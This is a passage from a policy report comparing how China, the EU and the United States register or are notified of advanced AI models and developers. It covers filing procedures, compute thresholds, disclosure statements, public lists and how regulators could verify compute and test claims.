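Qian estimates that review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for the deployment of an existing one. Filings for deployments rose noticeably about three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and filings for newly developed models rose about six months after the release. These delays fit the estimates, although the new models probably also took time to develop.

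Beijing has tried to speed up filing by giving companies individual guidance. City officials reported in February 2026 that this had cut the average filing time from four months to two (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). The city's figure may leave out time that companies spent on preparation. Sabio warns that no national deadline applies to the generative AI filing, so companies elsewhere can't count on a similar wait.

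Even two months is a long time in a market where developers release new models several times a year. But local governments often pay companies to file. Qian found that dozens of cities offered one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (roughly $70,000 to $700,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025.

These payments weaken one of the usual reasons for not registering, which is that filing costs money and brings nothing in return. They probably appeal most to companies that already wanted to launch a public product. A developer that wants to keep a model secret would have to give up that secrecy to collect the money.

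### Which models and services fall outside

The final Interim Measures have a narrower scope than the draft that the CAC published in April 2023. After public comments, the final version excluded organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. In *Balance and Development*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) explain that this greatly reduced the compliance burden during research and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI for their own office work.

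Qian also places military research outside the system, along with services that a developer builds for a single business customer. The system does cover selling the general public access through a programming interface, because the Measures treat that as providing a service.

Chinese companies also do not have to file services they offer only abroad, such as a Shanghai developer's chatbot for users in Brazil. Foreign services that reach the mainland public are covered, and Article 20 of the Measures allows the CAC to have other agencies block those that break the rules. Yin and colleagues report that the CAC reviews products more cautiously if they depend on foreign online services or infrastructure.

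These exclusions make sense if the aim is to control what the Chinese public reads, but less sense if the aim is to know which powerful models exist.

### Rules added in 2026

The main addition this year is a set of rules, in effect since 15 July 2026, on AI companions, which are services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. *New Rules on Human-Like AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Guo, 2026) reports that the rules include provisions on security assessments and algorithm filing. A provider must send an assessment to the provincial regulator in several situations, such as when its service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to *In Force Today: Human-Like AI Does Not Replace Humans* (Zhang and Cai, 2026).

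These rules add to the existing procedures. The CAC's latest list of generative AI filings includes one companion service, so a companion service can need the ordinary filing and then a further assessment as it grows. The new rules mostly address emotional dependence, manipulation and the protection of children, and don't introduce a test for dangerous capabilities.

The CAC has also begun to announce filings for models that run on a phone. It listed seven in July, including Apple Intelligence, and three more in September and October. These models can work offline, which makes them harder to supervise. The national standard therefore requires the phone to screen the model's output, keep safety logs, and update its keyword lists whenever it is online.

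National legislation could bring a bigger change. China still has no comprehensive AI law, but its economic planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up work on one, as Caixin reported in *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). It also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. These could cover training and internal use, which the filing system leaves out.

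### Whether a filing is really a licence

On paper, a filing is different from a licence. The 2022 rules require the regulator to grant an algorithm filing when the documents are complete, and the only ground they list for refusal is incomplete documents. The Interim Measures cover licences in a separate article, which requires providers to obtain any permit needed under other laws. A company that has completed its filing may still need a permit to publish news or offer medical services.

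In practice, the generative AI filing gives officials much more power than that. They test the model before launch, can send it back for changes and can turn it down after a second review. The Guangzhou bureau calls the provincial decision *shenpi* (examination and approval). According to Yin and colleagues, the CAC may take down public services that haven't filed, especially those with many users or illegal content.

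In 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT and told their developers that they lacked the necessary licence. This proves less about the dispute than it first appears to, because the store's message, quoted in *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), referred to earlier rules on synthetic media and to permits from the industry ministry. The message also came two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect.

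The case for calling the filing a licence is still stronger, at least for a new public service, because officials can refuse it over how the model behaves and the company can't lawfully launch without their agreement. Hadfield's term "licensing" fits the launch well. It fits later updates less well, since few of them seem to lead to a new filing, and it doesn't fit training or internal use at all.

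The CAC's public notices list only services that have completed the filing process, so a missing service may be undeclared, may be waiting for review, or may have failed it. In a pure registration system, a service would be missing only because nobody had declared it.

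## Notifying the European Commission of an advanced model

In the European Union, a provider only has to tell the European Commission that it has trained, or is about to train, a general-purpose AI model in the AI Act's most demanding tier. The provider does not have to wait for a reply before continuing, whereas Chinese officials test a finished service before the public can use it.

Article 51 of the AI Act defines systemic-risk models, and Article 52 sets out how the Commission learns of them. The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026.

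### Which models qualify

Both articles concern only general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Narrow models, such as those that only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather, don't qualify even if their training compute was well above that figure.

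A general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. It also enters if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates only a legal presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the provider can try to rebut it.

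The Commission may add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act. Its Joint Research Centre coordinated experts on ways to categorise models, and European Commission (2025) lists six reports from this work. Without a delegated act, the only triggers in the guidelines are based on compute, namely crossing 10^25 FLOP or heavily modifying a model already in the tier. On this reading, a developer that reached the frontier with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would have no duty to notify. Article 52 could support the opposite view, because it refers to the capabilities and not to the threshold.

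### Estimating compute and sending the notice

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its estimate exceeds the threshold. The guidelines add some rules for more complicated estimates. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results. It must include the compute behind any existing weights that it merges or starts from. It may leave out auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

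The notice gives the provider's compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider arrived at it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the notice doesn't have to cover the model's abilities, training data or safety measures at this stage. Providers send it through EU SEND, a platform that the guidelines describe as protecting the confidentiality of submissions.

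A provider that releases a systemic-risk model's weights for free must still notify the Commission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act's open-source exemptions do not cover these models.

The Commission relies heavily on the provider's own calculations. In November 2026, The Future Society and other civil society groups complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Such checks would make notices more accurate, but they would reveal an undeclared model only if officials also checked companies that had sent no notice.

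### Older models and models from outside the EU

Providers of some models above the threshold do not have to notify the Commission yet. A provider that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. This later deadline probably covers most of the models on Epoch AI's list that are available in Europe. Providers that on 2 August 2025 were still training a model for later release had only two weeks to notify the Commission.

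A developer outside Europe can also avoid the duty by clearly barring others from distributing or using its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. It would then have to notify the Commission of a model it did not train, and it might not know how much compute the training took.

### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

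A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue in its notice that the model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider should support with benchmark results or, if training hasn't finished, with forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe anything else that affects the model's abilities, including its architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and the tools it is likely to use.

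As a result, a developer gives officials much more information about its model by contesting the classification than by accepting it. A developer that accepts it sends little more than a number.

The Commission decides whether a model is among the "most advanced" by comparing it with the leading models at the time of notification, so the level of ability it implies can change. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 might well have a good case that it is not among the most advanced, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will have used more than eight times as much compute by the end of that year. The argument would be much harder to make for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

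The provider of a model with high-impact capabilities cannot avoid the classification by pointing to filters or other safeguards, because it must still keep assessing the risks and maintaining those safeguards.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the provider's duties. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission then rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification. If it accepts them, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete or misleading information.

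Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, which could matter more as the number of models grows. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission for a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, among other remedies. This would keep the number of such providers small, but officials would have to judge each case.

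### Models that nobody notified

The Commission itself can also place a model in the tier, which the Act calls designation. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that meets the condition, the provider's duties still run from the date the model met it, and the Commission may fine the provider for the missing notice.

The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to decide whether to designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. According to a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, these criteria include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider of such a model has no duty to notify the Commission, so the systemic-risk duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of the designation.

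The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act.

The provider can request a reassessment after six months, but it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. Article 52 contains no similar procedure for a model that entered the tier through notification, even if newer models have overtaken it.

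The Commission may learn of an undeclared model from someone other than its developer. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Those companies can report models they have access to. If a model has never left its developer, the most likely source is probably an employee.

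In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety code wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier developments. The office now seems to do some of this work, since it presented a review of new capabilities and incidents to the Act's advisory forum in November 2026. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The drafters had wanted 100 people in that unit.

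### What happens after notification

Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) requires much more information than the notice does.

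Each signatory writes a framework describing how it manages risk across the company. In the framework, the company explains which levels of risk it considers acceptable and what safeguards it would need at each level. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. This estimate gives officials some warning of models the company has not yet trained.

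The signatory also writes a model report for each model. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, explains that the report covers the model's characteristics and how the provider assessed and reduced its risks. The provider must submit it to the AI Office before placing the model on the market.

The table shows the deadlines for a company that estimates its compute on 1 March 2027 and plans to release the model on 1 October.

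| Step | Deadline | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will meet the condition | 15 March |
| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | 12 April |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after confirming it | 19 April |
| Submit the model report | Before release | 30 September |

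In this example, the AI Office could receive the model report more than five months after the framework. The guidelines encourage informal contact during training, so officials may learn more in the meantime. The European Commission says the office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025 and regards them as its preferred way of checking compliance.

The deadline for the model report depends on the model's release, so a signatory that notified the Commission and then kept its model in-house might never have to submit one, though it would still need a framework. The exception would be if the internal use itself counted as placing the model on the market.

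Signatories still have duties after they release a model. CSET notes that the code's risk management process also applies before a significant update. The code, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, requires signatories to reassess their framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. Smaller companies may be exempt from some of the reporting.

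### Providers that did not sign the code

A company that refuses to sign the code must still notify the Commission, because that duty comes from the Act. It must also tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the law. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. The guidelines set no deadline for this report.

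The Commission warns companies that have not signed the code that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since officials will know less about how they work. A company that signs only some of the code's chapters loses the benefit of the others. Signing is probably easier for a developer that already does most of what the code requires.

### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, but sets no date for the first version. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list. The Commission's *Article 52* page reproduces the requirement without linking to a list. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives providers a contact for notifications but doesn't mention a list.

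*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. But Mätzler reports that the AI Office put extra questions to providers of systemic-risk models when it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, so it must have some record of its own.

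Confidentiality is a good reason to keep some names off a public list, because a notice sent before training could reveal a project that the company hasn't announced. The argument is much weaker for models already on sale, because listing them would reveal little beyond their legal status. The Commission could add each model to the list on the day of its release.

Without a published list, a customer or researcher looking at a large model in Europe can't check whether its provider has notified the Commission. In China, anyone can look up a service's filing number. An EU list would still leave some doubt about any model not on it, since the Commission might have accepted the provider's arguments for an exemption.

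### The separate database for high-risk systems

The AI Act also provides for an EU database of high-risk AI systems, which covers systems used in sensitive areas. Entry depends on how people use a system, not on the compute behind it, so the database could include a small program and omit a systemic-risk model.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect in July 2026. According to the Council of the EU's summary, the original proposal would have eased this registration duty for providers that work in a high-risk area but conclude that their own system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or procedural task. The European Commission's updated text of the Act marks no changes to Article 52, so the procedure for notifying systemic-risk models remains the same.

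Requiring providers to register systems they consider exempt helps make the register more complete, because officials can see who has claimed the exemption and check whether the claim is right. The rules for systemic-risk models have no equivalent requirement. A provider that estimates its training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP keeps a record of the calculation but does not send anything to the Commission.

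## Registering a frontier developer in the United States

The United States has no national registration duty. The closest equivalent to the EU's notice is a form that New York will require from 1 January 2027 under section 1428 of its General Business Law, though the form doesn't include the names of any models. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires a similar filing and also starts in 2027. Two separate bills in Congress would create a national register of companies and a national registry of models.

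### What New York's form contains

Section 1428, as posted on the New York State Senate's website, requires a large frontier developer to give every name it does business under and the addresses of its main office and each office in New York. The developer must also name three contacts, the first of whom answers officials' questions.

The rest of the form concerns ownership. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did at any time in the previous five years. A company with a publicly traded parent only has to name owners of 50 percent or more, and few large public companies have such an owner. Officials may therefore get no owners' names from a publicly traded company, even though they learn a lot about who has backed its private competitor. The section includes no reason for collecting the names, but officials could use them to find a foreign government's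 stake or identify an old company under a new name.

The statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that receives it, so the office can ask for more information. This could let officials ask for a list of each company's frontier models without new legislation.

A statement lasts two years, but the developer must renew it sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the information changes materially. The rule about changes of owner is odd because the basic form doesn't identify any models, so an official could see that a company had renewed early without knowing which model it had sold.

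The companies that register also pay for the office. The Department of Financial Services divides the cost of administering the whole frontier AI law among large developers "in pro rata shares", but section 1428 doesn't specify how to calculate them. If the work cost $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million. A sixth company would reduce that to about $1.7 million. This gives registered companies a financial reason to report an unregistered competitor, though a weak one for businesses with more than $500 million in revenue.

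The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The section doesn't require the office to withhold the owners' names, so the office could apparently publish those too. Customers and journalists will be able to check whether a company has filed, but a company missing from the list may have broken the law, or it may not have to file because it has too little revenue or no model above the compute threshold.

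The duty to file covers only those who develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in New York. A company that offers a chatbot to New Yorkers presumably deploys its model there. A laboratory that trained and used its only frontier model entirely in Texas would not have to file.

### The office that keeps the list

The department's new AI office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is still very small. Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, joined as deputy director in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

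DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). This gave companies about seven weeks to file. The department can make detailed rules, but it doesn't appear to have issued any by early December.

New York also hasn't explained how it will deal with companies that don't register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to give specifics. The law provides for fines, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to pursue violations. It is less clear how either office would find a company that failed to register.

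DIGIT will learn about models mainly through other parts of the law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or modified frontier model. It must also report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. DIGIT could therefore receive an incident report from a developer that isn't on its list and isn't required to be.

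Every three months, large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Officials are most likely to learn this way about a model that nobody outside the company has used. However, the summary doesn't necessarily list models, so a company might leave out a new one it hadn't assessed. Its published safety framework must still explain how it manages the risks of internal use.

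New York took its transparency report requirement from California, whose law took effect in January 2026. Governor Hochul had objected that New York's original bill lacked "adequate specificity", and according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amendments addressed this by following California's law more closely. A transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and summarises the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer publishes it on its own website, and can use a system card (the technical document many companies already publish with a new model) if it contains the same information.

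California doesn't appear to keep a company register alongside these reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three state laws, lists developer filings only for New York and Illinois. To compile a list of frontier models, a Californian official would have to know which developers to look for and visit each one's website.

### The FRONTIER Act's register of companies

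Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it had five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. In June, Obernolte and Trahan had released a longer discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft left out the developer filings found in New York and Illinois, which means the sponsors added registration in the roughly seven weeks between the draft and the bill.

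The new duty is in section 4(k) of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives. A company would give the same information as in New York about its names, owners and contacts, list its offices throughout the United States, and renew the statement every year. The fees would cover only the cost of registration, while New York's assessments pay for the whole law. As in New York, the government would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

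The bill leaves out New York's rule that developers must provide whatever information the office requires. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the register, could prescribe the statement's "form and manner", but that power probably would not extend to adding questions about a company's models.

The bill also has a different test for who must register. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and that over the previous 36 months had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The figures include its affiliates, which makes it harder to avoid the duty by moving spending into a subsidiary. Spending counts however the company records it in its accounts.

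The test applies again on the first day of each month. After the law's first year, a company that first qualified on 1 March would have until 30 May to file.

The table shows how the tests apply to four hypothetical developers. Each has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and offers or uses it in New York.

| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending over three years | New York | FRONTIER Act bill |
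|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established chatbot company | $2 billion a year | $6 billion | Must register | Must register |
| Young laboratory with a few customers | $20 million a year | $1.5 billion | Exempt | Must register |
| Low-cost developer with a popular product | $600 million a year | $800 million | Must register | Exempt |
| Laboratory with no product | None | $3 billion | Exempt | Exempt |

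The bill's spending test improves on New York's because it covers the young laboratory. But a company must also meet the revenue condition, so the bill would still exclude the laboratory with no product, even though it spends twice as much. Removing the revenue condition would fix this, but the Under Secretary couldn't do so by regulation because the bill only allows the thresholds to be raised.

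The bill requires every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, to publish transparency reports and to report serious incidents. The laboratory with no product would therefore have to publish a report when it first released a model to outsiders. If it never released one and had no serious incident, the government might never hear from it.

These reports could also give officials something close to a register of released models. The bill requires at least part of each report to be machine-readable, so a program could collect the reports from developers' websites and build a list. Officials would still have to know which websites to search, and the company register would help with that only for large developers. A developer that released a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publishing its report but would have to send it to the Under Secretary by the time of the release.

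### Warner's registry of models

Under Senator Warner's Secure AI Act, S.5061, providers would enter each covered model in a registry at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before release. The registry would be public, according to King & Spalding.

Separately, the National Security Agency (NSA) would get the model's weights at least 21 days before release, along with the configuration files and software needed to run them. For a model due out on 1 March 2027, the NSA would need access by 8 February. The provider could apparently wait until 28 February to enter the model in the registry, so the NSA might know about it nearly three weeks before the public did.

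Companies would have a reason to delay registering, since an early entry in a public registry would reveal their plans to competitors. The registry would therefore be more useful to officials for checking models already on sale than for learning about new ones in advance.

The NSA couldn't block a release. It would share guidance about security threats, and the provider could decide whether to act on it. The provider could release the model after 21 days even if the NSA hadn't finished testing. King & Spalding notes that the bill has no procedure for resolving disagreements about the results and doesn't explain how companies would take part in a classified review.

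With two separate duties, NIST and the NSA could compare their records to find models that appear in only one set, which would mean the provider had missed a step. They wouldn't find providers that had ignored both duties this way.

Deciding what should count as one entry could be hard. The bill covers systems that combine several models, so a company might have to register a combination even if it trained none of the models and none was capable enough on its own. New York and the FRONTIER Act bill avoid this difficulty by listing companies, but a developer must still work out whether it has trained a frontier model.

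### Which kind of register is easier to check for gaps

A list of companies gives officials less information than a list of models, but it is easier for outsiders to check for gaps. Suppose eight developers meet the FRONTIER Act's test and seven have registered. The eighth has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and taken in more than $50 million. It has investors, employees and suppliers, and has probably appeared in the news. Officials could draw up their own list of likely companies and write to any that hadn't registered.

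Suppose those eight developers have 40 models that belong in a registry, and 39 are in it. A customer might notice that the last model is missing if it is already on sale, but there may be no public sign of it if its developer has released it only to a few confidential clients. Officials who know the developer's name can ask about the model, but they would still rely on an honest answer or an inspection.

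For this reason, a company register seems the better choice if a legislature can have only one. A complete list of companies is a realistic goal, and officials could then ask each company to list its models. New York's office may already have the power to do this.

### Voluntary testing

The White House added a voluntary framework in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to offer covered frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, as King & Spalding explains. If a company doesn't take part, officials can't tell whether it has no covered model or has chosen not to share one.

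Leading AI companies have suggested instead that the industry supervise itself through a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerages. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with them. Most brokerages that deal with the public have to join FINRA. If AI developers had to join a similar body, its membership list would work much like a company register. If membership were voluntary, the list would leave out the same companies as voluntary testing does.

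### The argument over state registers

Hochul has defended New York's law as necessary "to ensure technological progress does not come at our own peril". The White House opposes such state laws. An official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want uniform national standards, but they argue for federal oversight of the few companies that build the most advanced models.

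The patchwork argument is weak for registration, because a company that has told New York its owners and addresses could give Illinois and the federal government much the same answers with little extra work. The argument is stronger for other duties. Chip Dispatch notes that California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident while New York allows 72 hours, and that Illinois also requires independent audits.

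A better reason for a national register is that state laws leave gaps. A federal duty would cover a laboratory that works only in Texas, provided it met the financial conditions.

### Whether federal law could replace New York's duty

No federal statute currently overrides section 1428. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a single national policy on AI, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. The order announced a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with the policy, and the administration would have to persuade a court to block them.

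Congress could pre-empt the duty, meaning override it with a federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 discussion draft was narrower, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For three years, it would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how companies offer and use them.

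Section 1428 bars an unregistered company from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. A court might have struck out the ban on development and kept the rest. New York could then have required a company to register if it sold access to its model in the state, but perhaps not if it was still training the model.

The July bill would instead have overridden state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. New York's form, which covers names and owners, doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. But the bill puts its own registration duty in a section called "Transparency and Reporting", so a court might well have treated the form as a transparency rule.

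If the revised FRONTIER Act passed with its registration duty intact, a large developer could have to file with both New York and the federal government, because the act would leave stronger state laws in force. New York's office can accept compliance with federal rules in place of some of its own reporting duties, but it isn't clear that these include the disclosure statement.

None of the federal proposals is likely to become law before New York's duty begins. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form during this Congress. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by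 then.

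## What a filing tells the regulator and how it is protected

Chinese regulators reviewing a chatbot receive the company's test questions and list of blocked words. New York regulators will receive a company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The European Commission first receives a compute estimate and can request much more later. Longer filings are more useful, but they leave more room for error and contain more information that someone might want to steal.

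### The information in each regime

The table includes documents that companies send or publish after they first register, because the first form is often very short. In the EU column, the safety framework and model report come from companies that have signed the Code of Practice.

| Information | China | European Union | New York and the FRONTIER Act bill | How a regulator could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
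| Company's identity | Filing | Notice | Disclosure statement | Send questions or legal papers |
| Owners | Not among the main documents | Not in the notice or documentation form | Disclosure statement | Spot a foreign stake or a renamed company |
| Architecture and size | Filing describes the architecture | Documentation form | Not required | Check the compute estimate |
| Training compute | Filing describes computing resources | Notice | Not required | Compare the model with a legal threshold |
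| Hardware | Filing describes computing resources | Documentation form | Not required | Ask a data centre for its records |
| Training data | Safety report and labelling rules | Documentation form | Not required | Look into complaints about copyright or privacy |
| Test results | Safety report | Model report | Summary in the transparency report | Choose which tests to repeat |
| Safeguards | Safety report and keyword list | Safety framework and model report | Safety framework | See whether the controls work as described |
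| Release plans | Filing comes before launch | Model report comes before release | Transparency report, by the day of release | Decide which models to examine first |

In China, the provincial office and the CAC read the whole filing, while the public sees little more than the provider, its location, the model's name and the filing number. In the United States, anyone can read the safety frameworks and transparency reports on companies' websites, except the parts companies redact. The disclosure statement goes to one office, which publishes the names of the companies that have filed.

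The EU distinguishes more finely between the recipients of this information. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what providers of general-purpose models must document, including architecture, parameters, data, compute and energy use. Providers of systemic-risk models must add their test results and describe any red-teaming. The Code of Practice puts most of this into a *Model Documentation Form*, which has separate columns for the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model.

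Suppose a model has 300 billion parameters and took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The AI Office could see both figures, but a national authority would see only a range of 100 to 500 billion parameters and compute on the order of 10^25 FLOP. A provider that rounded 8 × 10^24 to the nearest power of ten would also report 10^25, so a national official might not know which side of the EU threshold a model was on.

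Companies that build on a model receive their part of the form without involving a regulator. The AI Office must request its part, explain the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for items it strictly needs at the time. This procedure works well enough for investigating one model, but it makes it hard to gather every provider's form and look for something unexpected.

According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), signatory providers must store earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market and protect them from unwanted alteration. An official could therefore ask in 2030 for the compute figure a company recorded in 2027.

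On the form, the provider gives evidence of the model's authenticity where possible, such as a secure hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the code. An official who found a copy of an open-weight model on a server could calculate its hash and look for a match in the provider's documentation, though a slightly modified copy wouldn't match. If customers can only use the model online, the provider may give a web address instead, but the provider could replace the model at that address at any time.

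The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would also cover monitoring after release. Developers would list the safety indicators they track, the results that would make them act, and the actions they would take. After an accident, officials could compare the developer's response with its plan.

### What officials can check

Some of this information needs little checking. A disclosure statement identifies the company and gives officials a contact, which they can verify by writing to the address. Chinese officials can use test accounts to confirm that a working model exists. New York's statement doesn't show that any particular model exists, and an EU notice sent before training describes only a plan. Officials have to check a company's claims about compute, training data and test results against other evidence.

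Compute is the easiest of these to check for consistency. Suppose a provider tells the AI Office that it used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and therefore had no duty to notify. The office can still request the provider's documentation form, because the documentation duty also applies to general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold. If the form lists 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the Commission's formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the figure the provider reported.

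The provider's figure of 9 × 10^24 would be correct if the model had a mixture-of-experts design and used only 100 billion parameters for each token. The AI Office can check this against the hardware field, where the provider must give the type of chip and the number of chip-days. Nvidia H100s running at half their top speed would need about 840,000 chip-days for the larger total and 210,000 for the smaller one.

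All these numbers come from the provider, so a dishonest provider could make them consistent with each other. To check them, officials would need records from someone else, such as a cloud company's invoices or an electricity bill. An electricity bill could help distinguish the two runs. If each chip and its cooling drew one kilowatt, the larger run would use about 20,000 megawatt-hours and the smaller one about 5,000. The form does include energy use, but the provider may estimate it from the computing resources, in which case it is not an independent check on the compute figure.

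Kyrychenko and colleagues note that open-source models are exempt from providing this documentation unless they are in the systemic-risk tier. An open-source developer that estimated its compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, might therefore have no form to show the AI Office. Officials could download the weights and count the parameters themselves, but the weights don't include a count of the training tokens.

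Test results are easier to check if officials can use the model. They can repeat a published benchmark, and Annex XI requires providers of systemic-risk models to describe their methods and measures as well as their scores. The officials' score may differ from the provider's even if the provider was honest, since a model can do much better with different instructions or tools. Officials would also need to know that the provider had given them the same version it tested. A hash could confirm this if they had the model file, but probably not if they used the model over the internet.

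Claims about training data are the hardest to verify. An inspector can sample the data a company provides, but can't easily tell whether the company left some of it out.

The FRONTIER Act bill would leave much of the checking to outsiders. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce its findings.

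Auditors and verifiers would have access to the developer's systems, staff and unredacted records, so they might find a model the developer hadn't mentioned. But the developer chooses and pays them. The bill bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Even so, an auditor that wants to be hired again may be reluctant to ask awkward questions. Neither auditors nor verifiers would be responsible for checking the names and addresses in the disclosure statement.

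### What 6,000 Chinese records reveal

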